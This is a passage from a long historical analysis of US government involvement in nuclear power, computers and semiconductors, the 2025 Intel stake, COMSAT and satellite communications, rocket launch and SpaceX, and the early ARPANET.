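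If that happens by January 2029, and Westinghouse looks likely to be worth at least $30 billion, the government can also require the company to offer shares to the public. Its claim on the cash would then become a warrant, a right to acquire shares during the next five years. The value of those shares depends on the value of the company, *V*, in billions of dollars:

value of the government's shares = 20% × (*V* − 17.5)

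If Westinghouse were worth $30 billion, the warrant would cover shares worth $2.5 billion, or about 8% of the company. At $60 billion, it would cover $8.5 billion, or about 14%. The stake would approach 20% only if the company's value rose far above that. The British government's claim on British Energy's cash worked similarly, but it was much larger and came after the company had failed.

The agreement was still unfinished in mid-2026. Cameco's *US Department of Energy to Jumpstart Nuclear Supply Chain and Accelerate Deployment* reports that in June the Department of Energy made a conditional offer to lend up to $17.5 billion for parts for as many as ten reactors. Cameco said it was still discussing the October partnership separately. Westinghouse filed to sell shares to the public at the end of July, according to Camacho's *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO* (2026). The sale had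 not yet taken place by 22 October, when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Westinghouse is adding more fuel to a nuclear revival ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans for a $1 billion fuel factory in South Carolina.

South Korea may provide much of the money for the reactors. On 1 October 2026 the US and South Korean governments outlined a $120 billion plan for six Westinghouse reactors and two Korean ones, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). The first $10 billion is due by the end of the year, mainly for parts that take a long time to make. Korean companies would also buy a minority stake in Westinghouse. *K원전, 종주국 미국에 역수출… 막대한 전력 판로는 아직 미정* (강, 2026), a Seoul newspaper report, puts the stake under negotiation at 5 to 10% and notes that it is not yet settled who will buy the electricity.

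The plan does not seem to satisfy the condition for the American government's stake. It names no sites, and RTTNews' *Cameco Says South Korea Plans $120 Bln Investment In U.S. Nuclear Projects* (2026) reports that the plan's terms are non-binding. Even if the stake takes effect and the government uses its warrant, Westinghouse would become a mixed company with a minority state shareholder. Brookfield and Cameco would keep the company but give up part of their future profits in exchange for orders.

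## Computers and semiconductors

ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer, ran its first job in late 1945, a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Military money paid for most American computer research over the next decade, and in 1962 the armed forces and the space programme bought nearly every integrated circuit, or semiconductor chip, that American firms made. Congress reserved nuclear reactors for the state until 1954 but put no such limit on computers or semiconductors, and private companies owned most of both industries almost from the start.

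### ENIAC and the first computer companies

During the Second World War the US Army needed firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim at a given range. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out one trajectory. In June 1943 the Army signed a contract with the University of Pennsylvania for ENIAC, a machine that could do it in seconds. The physicist John Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert led the design. ENIAC cost nearly $500,000 and was ready only after the war ended.

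The university had agreed that Eckert and Mauchly could patent their inventions. In March 1946 a new research director asked the staff to sign over all future patents to the university. The two men resigned and started a company to build computers for sale. Norberg, a historian of computing, counts two other start-ups in the field by 1950, as well as four large firms: IBM, Raytheon, Bendix and Burroughs.

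The ENIAC patent never gave anyone control of the industry. In 1941 John Vincent Atanasoff of Iowa State University showed a prototype electronic adder to John Mauchly, who later co-invented ENIAC. *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history *Creating the Computer*, traces the patent's invalidation in 1973 to this visit.

Public agencies were the start-ups' main customers. The National Bureau of Standards ordered Eckert and Mauchly's first three Univac commercial computers for the Census Bureau and the Air Force. The work ran late, their company ran short of money, and Remington Rand bought it in 1950. The Bureau of Standards and Los Alamos also built their own computers. The Bureau of Standards' machine, SEAC, was the first working stored-program electronic computer in the country, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

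The US government knew how to make computers and could have kept making them. But the National Bureau of Standards lost most of its research money in the mid-1950s, amid disputes over science policy and battery additives. The nuclear laboratories became important customers of private firms. IBM built its 701 computer partly because it had assurances that Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one.

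The Navy kept its wartime codebreaking team together through demobilization by letting private investors employ it. Two of the team's engineers and their business partners founded Engineering Research Associates in St. Paul in 1946, and the Navy moved its computing laboratory there from Dayton.

### SAGE and the rise of IBM

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force wanted a network of computers that could combine radar reports and track enemy bombers. MIT created Lincoln Laboratory at the Air Force's request to develop the system, known as SAGE. The design grew out of Whirlwind, an MIT computer that had begun in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. The Navy was planning to cut Whirlwind's budget from $1.15 million a year to $250,000 when the Air Force stepped in to fund it.

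IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 of its employees worked on the project. It also gained experience with magnetic-core memory and large real-time systems, which it used in an airline reservation system in the 1960s. The Air Force got 23 control centres by 1963, at a cost of $8 billion to $12 billion, but by then missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat.

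The National Research Council credits SAGE with helping IBM become the world's largest computer manufacturer. But IBM also had advantages that predated SAGE. It already dominated the American market for punched-card machines in the 1930s and knew the business customers who would later buy computers. SAGE also strengthened IBM's competitors. MIT licensed core memory to many manufacturers, and Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation.

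### Federal money and the commercial market

In 1950 the American government spent three times as much on computer research and development (R&D) as all of industry. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* tracks the federal share of R&D at computer hardware companies.

| Period | Federal share of hardware makers' R&D | Main source of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | perhaps 60% | Government at first, with business growing quickly from mid-decade |
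| Mid-1960s | about a third | Business, though the government dominated the market for the fastest machines |
| 1975 | 22% | Business |
| 1980 | 13% | Business |
| 1990 | 6% | Business, with the government important only in a few niches |
| 1997 | 0.4% | Business |

The government's share of R&D funding varied widely around these averages from company to company. In 1963 it paid for 35% of IBM's computer R&D, 40% of Control Data's and 50% of Burroughs's, while Honeywell and RCA financed most of their own. Purchases are harder to measure. The Army surveyed every stored-program computer in the country between 1957 and 1961 and found that government agencies and their contractors used a large share of them.

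The table also understates how long the state mattered to basic advances, because most corporate R&D is development, or work on particular products. If development is left out, the government still paid for about 40% of American computer research in the early 1980s, as the National Research Council notes. The figures for the 1990s are less reliable, because statisticians may have reclassified IBM as a software and services company.

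### The transistor and the 1956 consent decree

AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in December 1947 and showed it to the armed forces shortly before announcing it publicly in 1948. The military did not classify it. During the 1950s the Defense Department paid for about a quarter of Bell Labs' transistor research.

AT&T had good reason to share the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department had sued to separate the company from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, and a monopoly on transistors would have strengthened the government's case. The armed forces also wanted more than one supplier. In 1952 AT&T taught its manufacturing methods to firms that paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. Texas Instruments was one of them, and the Japanese company that became Sony bought a licence soon afterwards.

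A consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, ended the case in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents royalty-free to almost any American firm. The decree also kept AT&T mostly to telephones, so the company that had invented the transistor could not go on to dominate the commercial chip market.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether the free licences led to more invention. They paired Bell patents with patents from other owners that closely resembled them in age, technology and earlier citations. They then compared how often later patents cited each group. In simplified form:

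effect = change in citations to Bell patents − change in citations to matched patents

The matched patents show what would probably have happened without the decree. In the 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the decree increased follow-on inventions by 17%, mostly at young and small companies. In the published article, they find a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. AT&T still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from Western Electric, so rivals lacked customers and had little use for the free patents.

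The study can't measure the decree's effect on the transistor, because firms had been buying transistor licences since 1952. It does show that the American government opened a private company's technology to other firms without owning any of it.

### Minuteman, Apollo and second sources

In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit, which put several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Their companies paid for the original work. At the time, the Army and the Air Force were funding other ways to make electronics smaller, but these had little success.

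Military and space agencies contributed more as customers. In 1962 the Air Force's contractor chose Texas Instruments' circuits for the improved Minuteman missile, and MIT chose Fairchild's design for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. The economist John Tilton compiled the best-known figures on what followed.

| Year | US production of integrated circuits | Military share | Average price |
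|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

Military purchases rose from $4 million to about $115 million over these six years, although their share of production fell. The military paid $50 a chip for early orders, which let manufacturers improve their methods and lower their prices enough to attract civilian buyers.

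The armed forces also disliked depending on a single factory, so their second-source rules often required a company that wanted a large order to help a competitor make the same part. The company might hand over designs, production instructions and sometimes engineers. This protected the military if a supplier had a strike or went bankrupt, and it spread know-how that patents alone would not have conveyed.

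The government's influence shrank as the civilian market grew. Its share of R&D in the electronic components industry fell from 38% in 1972 to 11% in 1990, while the industry's total R&D grew from $330 million to $4 billion. The Defense Department spent about a billion dollars on a programme for very fast military chips, but Flamm thinks the programme produced little for the money.

### Why neither industry became state property

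The civilian market grew too late to explain why the state never took ownership of computer and semiconductor manufacturers, though it does explain why federal influence faded. The government was the main customer for computers around 1950 and almost the only customer for integrated circuits in 1962. It had the most power over the manufacturers in those years, and buying them would have been cheapest then. Eckert and Mauchly's company, for example, was close to failure before Remington Rand bought it. Congress wasn't opposed to state ownership in principle, since it had created the atomic energy monopoly in 1946.

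The government's success as a buyer is a better explanation. It could specify a computer for air defence or a chip for a missile, pay for the risky early work and change suppliers if the product was poor. Synthetic rubber had required state-owned plants because private firms doubted the plants would be useful after the war. Computer and chip makers were willing to build their own factories before a civilian market existed because they expected to sell similar products to businesses.

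Governments can rely on buying a technology only if suppliers can deliver it. France had more than 20 airframe makers in the 1920s, but its air ministers still could not get the industry they wanted from them. The United States had several electronics firms that could deliver, some with wartime experience in radar. It also had an expected civilian market, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. France and Britain had weaker computer and chip industries, and in both countries the state became an owner.

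### Bull and Inmos

Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, ran out of money in the early 1960s, and the American company General Electric took control of it in 1964. In the same period the United States held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. The French government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which subsidized a new French-owned manufacturer. That firm merged with Bull in 1976, when Honeywell owned the American share of Bull.

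In 1982 François Mitterrand's Socialist government took majority control of Bull and cut Honeywell's stake from 47% to about 20%. One motive was to reduce dependence on American technology, but the takeover was also part of a much wider nationalization programme. Bull then lost large sums, and the state put in billions of francs before giving up its majority in the mid-1990s. In 2025 the French government agreed to buy the supercomputer business descended from Bull.

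Britain created a chip company instead of taking one over. In 1978 the National Enterprise Board, a state investment body, founded Inmos to make memory chips and a new kind of processor, and committed £50 million to it. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government sold the state's stake, about three-quarters of the company, to the private firm Thorn EMI. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson, which belonged to French and Italian state groups.

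Both governments were trying to fill a gap that their private firms had left, which fits the explanation that states take over when they lack capable private suppliers. But the state-owned firms did not catch up with the American and Japanese leaders, and neither government remained an owner for long.

### Fairchild, SEMATECH and the CHIPS Act

By the mid-1980s Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips, and the American government became more involved again. In October 1986 the Japanese firm Fujitsu agreed to buy 80% of Fairchild. The commerce and defence secretaries objected that the armed forces would depend on a foreign supplier, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild's owner, the oil services company Schlumberger, was already foreign-controlled, so the objection was largely to Japanese ownership. An American competitor, National Semiconductor, then bought Fairchild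 for less. The government had stopped the sale to Fujitsu by pressure, much as the Navy had stopped General Electric's sale of radio alternators in 1919. In 1988 Congress gave the president explicit power to block foreign acquisitions that threatened national security.

Fourteen American chipmakers formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987. The Defense Department matched their contributions with about $100 million a year until 1996. The members ran the consortium, which concentrated on manufacturing methods and equipment. American firms regained market share in those years, though how much SEMATECH contributed is uncertain. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that the consortium reduced its members' total R&D spending by about $300 million a year. The members may have saved this money by no longer duplicating one another's work, but in that case they could have paid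 for the consortium without federal money.

Worried that most advanced chips came from Taiwan, Congress offered the industry about $52 billion in support through the CHIPS Act of 2022. Companies that took the grants had to limit their expansion in China, but they kept ownership of the factories.

### The Intel stake

Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act. It had fallen behind in chips for AI and needed money for its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. It had received $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the remaining grants, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). On 7 August Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his ties to China. The two men met four days later, and Trump has said he asked for 10% of the company.

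A Commerce Department lawyer then offered to release the grants in exchange for shares. Intel's notes of a call with him have since become public in a lawsuit by a shareholder, Richard Paisner. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* quotes the lawyer's warning against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The directors found the terms unattractive but approved them within days.

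Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its official notice to investors, sets out the agreement of 22 August.

| Part of the deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shares issued first | 274.6 million, in exchange for $5.7 billion of grants |
| Shares held in escrow | 158.7 million, for release as Intel receives $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government |
| Warrants | The right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51% |
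| Votes | The Commerce Department must vote with Intel's board, except where a vote threatens the agreement or Intel's relationship with the government |
| Resale | None for a year, then only through broadly syndicated offerings |

The two blocks of shares make up the 9.9% stake that Intel announced, which came with no seat on the board. The warrants discourage Intel from giving up its foundries. If it did so while its shares were trading at price *P*, the government could make a profit at the other shareholders' expense:

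value of the warrants = 240.5 million × (*P* − $20)

At $62.54, the closing price on 1 December 2026, that would be about $10.2 billion. But the government gave up some control over what Intel had to build. The original grants depended on Intel finishing factories and reaching production targets. Kasanmascheff, in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that the two sides dropped these milestones for the $5.7 billion. The government's votes as a shareholder were also restricted.

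The investment has gained value, though unevenly. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a critical column in the Los Angeles Times, values it at $61.7 billion at the share price's peak on 30 June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December. Both figures include the shares in escrow. Intel had released only about 24 million of the escrowed shares by late September, so the government owned roughly 299 million shares outright, worth about $18.7 billion at the December price.

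Paisner argues the deal was unlawful. Intel's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss his suit, saying the board did negotiate and obtained better terms, including immediate payment. The Justice Department says the CHIPS Act allows the deal. Intel had warned investors that a court or Congress might later find it unauthorized. The legal question extends beyond Intel, because at least four federal agencies now hold stakes in companies and only one has clear authority from Congress to own shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*.

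The way the government obtained its minority stake in Intel is stronger evidence of its power than the stake itself. Intel's directors gave in to a threat of unspecified consequences, much as British Marconi's directors had given in to the fear of legislation in 1919. Washington has also used export licences to extract money from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its sales of one chip to China, and later 25% of its sales of a more powerful one.

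## Communications satellites and rocket launch

In 1960 AT&T offered to build a communications satellite at its own expense, as the first step towards a worldwide system. The American government was leaving computers and chips to private companies, but it would not let AT&T own this technology. In 1962 Congress wrote the charter for a new company, COMSAT, and gave it international satellite communications. Rocket launch moved in the opposite direction. The state ran it at first, but by the 2010s it was buying launches as a service, and one private company, SpaceX, came to dominate the supply.

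### AT&T's Telstar

The first telephone cable across the Atlantic, laid in 1956, cost $30 million to $50 million and carried 36 calls at a time. John Pierce of AT&T's Bell Labs estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000, and he wondered whether one might be worth a billion dollars.

In September 1960, AT&T approached NASA, the civilian space agency, about an experimental transatlantic satellite, according to Whalen's *The Rise and Fall of COMSAT*. AT&T would pay for everything except the foreign ground stations, including the launch, which it hoped NASA would carry out. NASA's head replied that he could not answer while the government was still studying "issues of national policy", though two weeks later he said in a speech that private industry would develop satellite communications. On 21 October AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to go ahead. The request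 surprised the government, which had no policy for dealing with it, Whalen adds in a short history for NASA, *Communications Satellites*.

AT&T was prepared to spend about $500 million on a global system of 55 satellites, according to *Telstar*, an article on Space.com. Bell Labs built six Telstar satellites with company money, and AT&T paid NASA $6 million to launch two of them. The first went up on 10 July 1962 and relayed live television across the Atlantic.

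AT&T depended on the government for the launch because the only American rockets able to reach orbit were converted missiles. NASA was also paying for two rival designs, Relay from RCA and Syncom from Hughes Aircraft. Telstar and Relay flew in fairly low orbits and moved across the sky, so continuous service would need dozens of them. Syncom was to fly about 35,800 km above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and stays above the same spot. Three such satellites could cover most of the world. Hughes had paid for the early design work before NASA ordered three Syncoms in 1961 for about $4 million, according to Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*.

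### Three proposals for ownership

By early 1962 Congress was considering three main plans. In March, Television Digest's *Space Communications Dispute Aired* (1962) set out their terms and backers.

| Plan | Who would own the system | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers only | Telephone and telegraph companies, which would buy at least five shares each at $100,000 a share | Senator Kerr, the FCC |
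| Chartered company open to investors | The public, through voting shares at $1,000 each; carriers could also buy a second class of shares with no vote or dividend | President Kennedy |
| Public ownership | The federal government | Senators Kefauver and Morse |

AT&T argued that the international carriers should own the system because they had the experience to run it. Kennedy found merit in only one argument for carrier ownership. Regulators let carriers set prices that earned a fair return on their total investment, known as the rate base. If satellites counted toward the rate base, carriers could spread early losses over all their customers, while a separate company might have to charge high prices to survive. Kennedy meant his second class of shares to capture this advantage, since carriers could add those shares to their rate base.

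Kennedy still rejected ownership by the carriers alone. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1962), he called the system "a government-created monopoly" and said that every investor had an equal right to own part of it. *Broadcasting* (1962) reported that Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department told Congress it would be "unconscionable" to give the monopoly to a few communications companies after the public had spent so much on the technology. Kefauver accepted much of this reasoning but thought AT&T would dominate any private company, no matter who could buy the shares.

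The equipment makers also had reason to fear AT&T, because it had its own manufacturing arm. Hughes, which opposed Kerr's bill, claimed it could connect 90% of the world's telephones for about $100 million, a fifth of what AT&T expected to spend. RCA supported Kennedy's plan but would not promise to invest in it.

Time's *Silence in the Senate* recounts how ten Democratic senators filibustered the bill that summer, calling it a "giveaway" to AT&T. On 14 August the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, the first time it had cut off a filibuster since 1927. The next day it set aside Morse's amendment for a government-owned system by 73 votes to 13, according to Voteview, and it soon passed the bill by 66 to 11. Federal ownership had much less support in satellites than in nuclear power, where a majority of senators had backed state-owned reactors six years earlier.

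### The Communications Satellite Act

Kennedy signed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* on 31 August. It authorized a for-profit company that would "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". The ownership rules were a compromise between Kennedy's plan and Kerr's. Carriers approved by the FCC could buy up to half the shares, this time with voting rights, and the public could buy the rest at no more than $100 each. No investor other than a carrier could hold more than 10% of the voting stock. Foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the shares outside the carriers' half, a limit similar to the one on RCA in 1919.

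Comsat's board had fifteen members. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not choose a majority even though it was the largest shareholder.

The government's powers over the company went well beyond its three directors:

- The president approved the articles of incorporation and supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments.
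- The FCC regulated its rates, approved the technical design of its system and any later share issue or borrowing, and could order it to expand.
- The State Department could ask the FCC to require a link to a particular country if it judged this to be in the national interest.
- NASA supplied the launches and charged for them.
- The attorney general could take the company to court for acting against the purposes of the act.

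Congress allowed other satellite systems if the government had "unique" needs or the national interest required them, and the armed forces soon launched their own. But COMSAT had a monopoly on international commercial satellite traffic. It was the only link between American carriers and international satellites, and it sold capacity to those carriers instead of competing for their customers (*The Great Satellite Shootout*, Regulation, 1985).

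### From Intelsat to Lockheed Martin

COMSAT raised $200 million in 1964 by selling shares at $20 each, and AT&T bought about 29% of them. The money was supposed to pay for dozens of satellites in lower orbits. COMSAT instead turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA and chose a Hughes satellite based on Syncom. Early Bird, launched on 6 April 1965, could carry 240 calls. A circuit cost carriers $64,000 a year at first and about $10,000 by the early 1980s. But Pelton, who worked for COMSAT and later Intelsat, says many national telephone monopolies kept the savings instead of cutting customers' bills.

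The US government first expected COMSAT to make a separate agreement with each country. The European telephone authorities negotiated as a group and insisted on an international organization, which became Intelsat in August 1964. COMSAT managed Intelsat and initially owned more than half of it, but needed the votes of at least three other members to pass a decision. A former American official recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that other countries saw COMSAT as "kind of a government entity".

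COMSAT never had the same monopoly in the domestic market. In June 1972 the FCC decided to let any company with enough money and technical skill apply to run a domestic satellite service, because it thought choosing a single system would be "unwise". Western Union launched the first American domestic satellite, Westar, in 1974. COMSAT had to put any domestic business into a separate subsidiary, and until 1982 the FCC barred it from serving domestic customers directly.

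Competition in international services took longer. In the 1980s Rene Anselmo's company PanAmSat and four others asked the FCC for permission to run independent systems. The Reagan administration agreed to allow private business networks but tried to protect Intelsat's public telephone traffic. Pelton points out that this separation was hard to enforce, because a company's private exchange could pass ordinary calls onto its private satellite network.

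The defence contractor Lockheed Martin agreed to buy COMSAT in 1998. The FCC and the Justice Department cleared its purchase of the first 49% a year later (Via Satellite, *Comsat Takeover OK'd*, 1999), but the 1962 act still barred it from buying the rest. The ORBIT Act of March 2000 removed the limits on owning COMSAT and pressed Intelsat to privatise. Lockheed completed the $2 billion purchase on 3 August, according to The Washington Times (2000), and later sold COMSAT's international satellite business to Intelsat.

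Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its former members were still large shareholders at first, and the FCC did not find until 2005 that Intelsat had diluted their holdings enough to satisfy the ORBIT Act (Via Satellite's *FCC Says Intelsat In Compliance With ORBIT Act* (2005)). SES, a rival from Luxembourg, bought Intelsat in July 2025.

### What AT&T lost

COMSAT was a mixed company for 38 years. The government owned none of its shares, but it wrote the charter and appointed a fifth of the board. At RCA, by comparison, the government's only presence at board meetings was an invited naval officer.

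The creation of COMSAT is a doubtful example of a takeover. AT&T kept its satellites, patents and telephone network, and no business changed hands. But it lost the chance to own a global satellite system, much as Standard Oil lost the chance to own synthetic rubber. AT&T received a large shareholding in COMSAT as partial compensation, and sold it in 1973.

The case that the government took over satellite communications is strongest if the technology was already private. In *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*, Whalen argues that AT&T and Hughes developed most of it and that a market existed before the government intervened, but Kennedy called satellite communications a "Federally-developed enterprise". Both descriptions are partly right, though COMSAT's choice of satellite supports Kennedy's more. COMSAT's Early Bird descended from Syncom, which Hughes had designed but NASA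 had paid to build and fly. AT&T had wanted to build a system that used a different kind of satellite.

COMSAT is probably best described as a case in which the state blocked a private plan and created a mixed company in its place. It belongs in a count of how often governments stop a dominant company from controlling a new technology, but not in a count of owners who lost a working business. Kennedy expected the system to be "a dramatic demonstration of our leadership" in space, and his officials didn't want AT&T to extend its monopoly there. These motives mattered more than military need.

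### State-run launch and the Shuttle

Private firms built the American rockets of the 1960s but sold them to the government, not to satellite owners. Douglas made the Delta, and General Dynamics made the Atlas. For a launch on a Delta, NASA bought the rocket, prepared and launched it with contractors' help, and billed the satellite's owner.

This gave Washington a veto over foreign satellites as well as American ones. President Johnson's policy was to refuse to launch any commercial system that might compete with Intelsat. In 1968 NASA therefore turned down a request to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. NASA later agreed to launch two Symphonie satellites on the condition that they not provide a commercial service. The episode strengthened the French case for a European rocket.

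The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, increased the state's control. NASA owned the vehicles, and federal policy made the Shuttle the main launcher for civilian and military payloads. The government planned to stop buying Delta and Atlas rockets. To fill the Shuttle's cargo bay, NASA offered flights to commercial customers at well below full cost.

The Reagan administration wanted the manufacturers to take over the older rockets and sell launches. But in 1982 a small Texas company had needed to seek approval from many agencies for one short test flight. The Commercial Space Launch Act of October 1984 put the Department of Transportation in charge of licensing and let private companies use government launch sites. Still, few customers would pay the full price of a private rocket while NASA was selling subsidized rides, so legal permission was not enough to create an industry, as had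 also been the case with nuclear power in 1954.

### Challenger and the return of private rockets

The Air Force had never liked relying on the Shuttle alone, and in 1985 it won permission to buy ten large expendable rockets as a backup. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The remaining Shuttles did not fly again for more than two and a half years. Titan and Delta rockets also failed in the spring of 1986, leaving the United States with almost no way to launch large satellites.

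In August Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites, apart from those that needed the Shuttle or mattered to foreign policy. This removed the subsidized competitor. Military orders then revived the rocket factories. In January 1987 the Air Force chose McDonnell Douglas to build the Delta II, mainly to launch GPS satellites whose launch could no longer wait for the Shuttle, and the company sold the same rocket to private customers. McDonnell Douglas made the first licensed commercial launch to orbit in August 1989, for a British television company.

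In 1988 Congress required launch companies to insure themselves against third-party damage claims, up to $500 million, and the government promised to seek funding for roughly the next $1.5 billion. The arrangement resembled the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear reactors. In 1990 Congress told NASA to buy launch services for most of its satellites from private companies.

The state therefore began opening rocket launch to private companies with a change of policy in 1983 and 1984, but it took an accident to make that policy work. The state also kept the main launch sites, licensed every flight and remained the largest customer, so it gave up less than it might seem.

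### Europe, Russia and China

European governments paid to develop the Ariane rocket, which first flew in December 1979. Three months later they gave its commercial operation to Arianespace, a company with public and private shareholders. The French space agency held about a third of the shares, and aerospace firms and banks held most of the rest. Pelton traces Arianespace's origins partly to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat. After the Challenger accident, Arianespace won about half of the world's commercial launch business.

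An American firm that hoped to sell Delta launches complained that European governments were subsidizing Arianespace. Reagan dismissed the complaint in 1985, largely because Europe's practices were not very different from NASA's. The French space agency later sold its shares in Arianespace, which now belongs mainly to ArianeGroup, a joint venture of Airbus and Safran. European governments nevertheless paid for most of the development of its current rocket, Ariane 6, and subsidize the rocket's operation.

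Russia sold launches to foreign customers in the 1990s through joint ventures with American companies, but the state kept the factories. In 2015 it merged the space agency and most of the industry into a state corporation, Roscosmos. Roscosmos lost most of its Western customers after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

China's main launch provider is also a state company, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The government has allowed private investment in rockets since 2014, and several private firms have reached orbit, but the state company still carries out most of the country's launches. The United States, by contrast, has almost entirely replaced state-run launch with private launch.

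### Fixed-price contracts and SpaceX

After 1986 the American government still bought many rockets under contracts that covered the maker's costs. By the end of 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the two main suppliers of military launches, had merged their rocket businesses into United Launch Alliance.

NASA tried another method that year, because it was about to retire the Shuttle and would need someone else to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones, such as a design review or a test flight. The companies had to raise the rest of the money and would own what they built. NASA chose SpaceX, founded by Elon Musk in 2002, and Rocketplane Kistler. When Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended its agreement and gave the remaining funds to Orbital Sciences.

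In December 2008 NASA ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy at the time. The state could have bought it cheaply, as it could have bought the first computer makers, but it only wanted the deliveries. SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft reached the station in 2012 and carried its first astronauts in 2020.

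The savings appear to have been large. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the first version of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion with its traditional methods, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million. NASA's estimates come from a cost model, so the exact saving is uncertain, but no plausible error would eliminate it.

In 2025 SpaceX launched the Falcon 9 about 165 times, roughly half of the world's orbital launches and more than four-fifths of America's. About three-quarters of those flights carried satellites for Starlink, the company's own internet service, so SpaceX's share of the launches that other customers buy is smaller, though still dominant.

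### The dispute of June 2025

On 5 June 2025 Trump and Musk fell out in public over a tax and spending bill. Trump wrote that cancelling Musk's government contracts would be the easiest way to save money. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the space station. Boeing's alternative, Starliner, had returned from its troubled test flight in 2024 without its crew. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

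Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials. Its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so the act was a weak legal basis for taking over a company. Bannon held no office, and the administration did not adopt his proposal.

Officials did review SpaceX's contracts and, according to press reports, concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them. NASA and Pentagon officials also urged rival companies to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster. By the autumn, Trump and Musk were on good terms again, and SpaceX had kept its main contracts.

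Dependence on one supplier, SpaceX, gave the government a stronger motive for a takeover, because a single owner could threaten to strand its astronauts. It also made a takeover riskier, since a fight with the owner or the loss of key engineers could have interrupted launches the government needed. But the government could pressure SpaceX without owning it. The company needed federal licences to fly, leased its main launch pads from NASA and the armed forces, and stood to lose billions of dollars in contracts.

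The Space Force had already begun to spread its orders. In April 2025 it planned to give 28 of 54 important military launches over the following years to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and seven to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. The armed forces had also spread their orders among chip makers in the 1960s, but in this case SpaceX's competitors had rockets that were still new. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan had been certified for military missions only the month before, and Blue Origin's New Glenn had flown once.

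## The internet, encryption and GPS

The internet, encryption and GPS all have military roots, but they reached the public differently from rocket launch. The American government built the network that grew into the internet, then stopped paying for its main backbone in 1995, when private carriers could replace it. The government tried to restrict strong encryption but had largely given up by 2000. It let everyone use GPS signals but kept the satellites.

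### ARPANET and the offer to AT&T

In the late 1960s the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for ARPANET, a network that let its researchers use one another's computers. ARPANET linked four sites by December 1969. It used packet switching, which splits a message into small blocks, sends them separately over shared lines and reassembles them at the other end. The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) built the switches under contract, and AT&T leased ARPA the lines.

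ARPA had no legal authority to operate a communications service, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. In 1971 Larry Roberts, the head of its computing office, began looking for someone to take over the network, and he approached AT&T, which declined.

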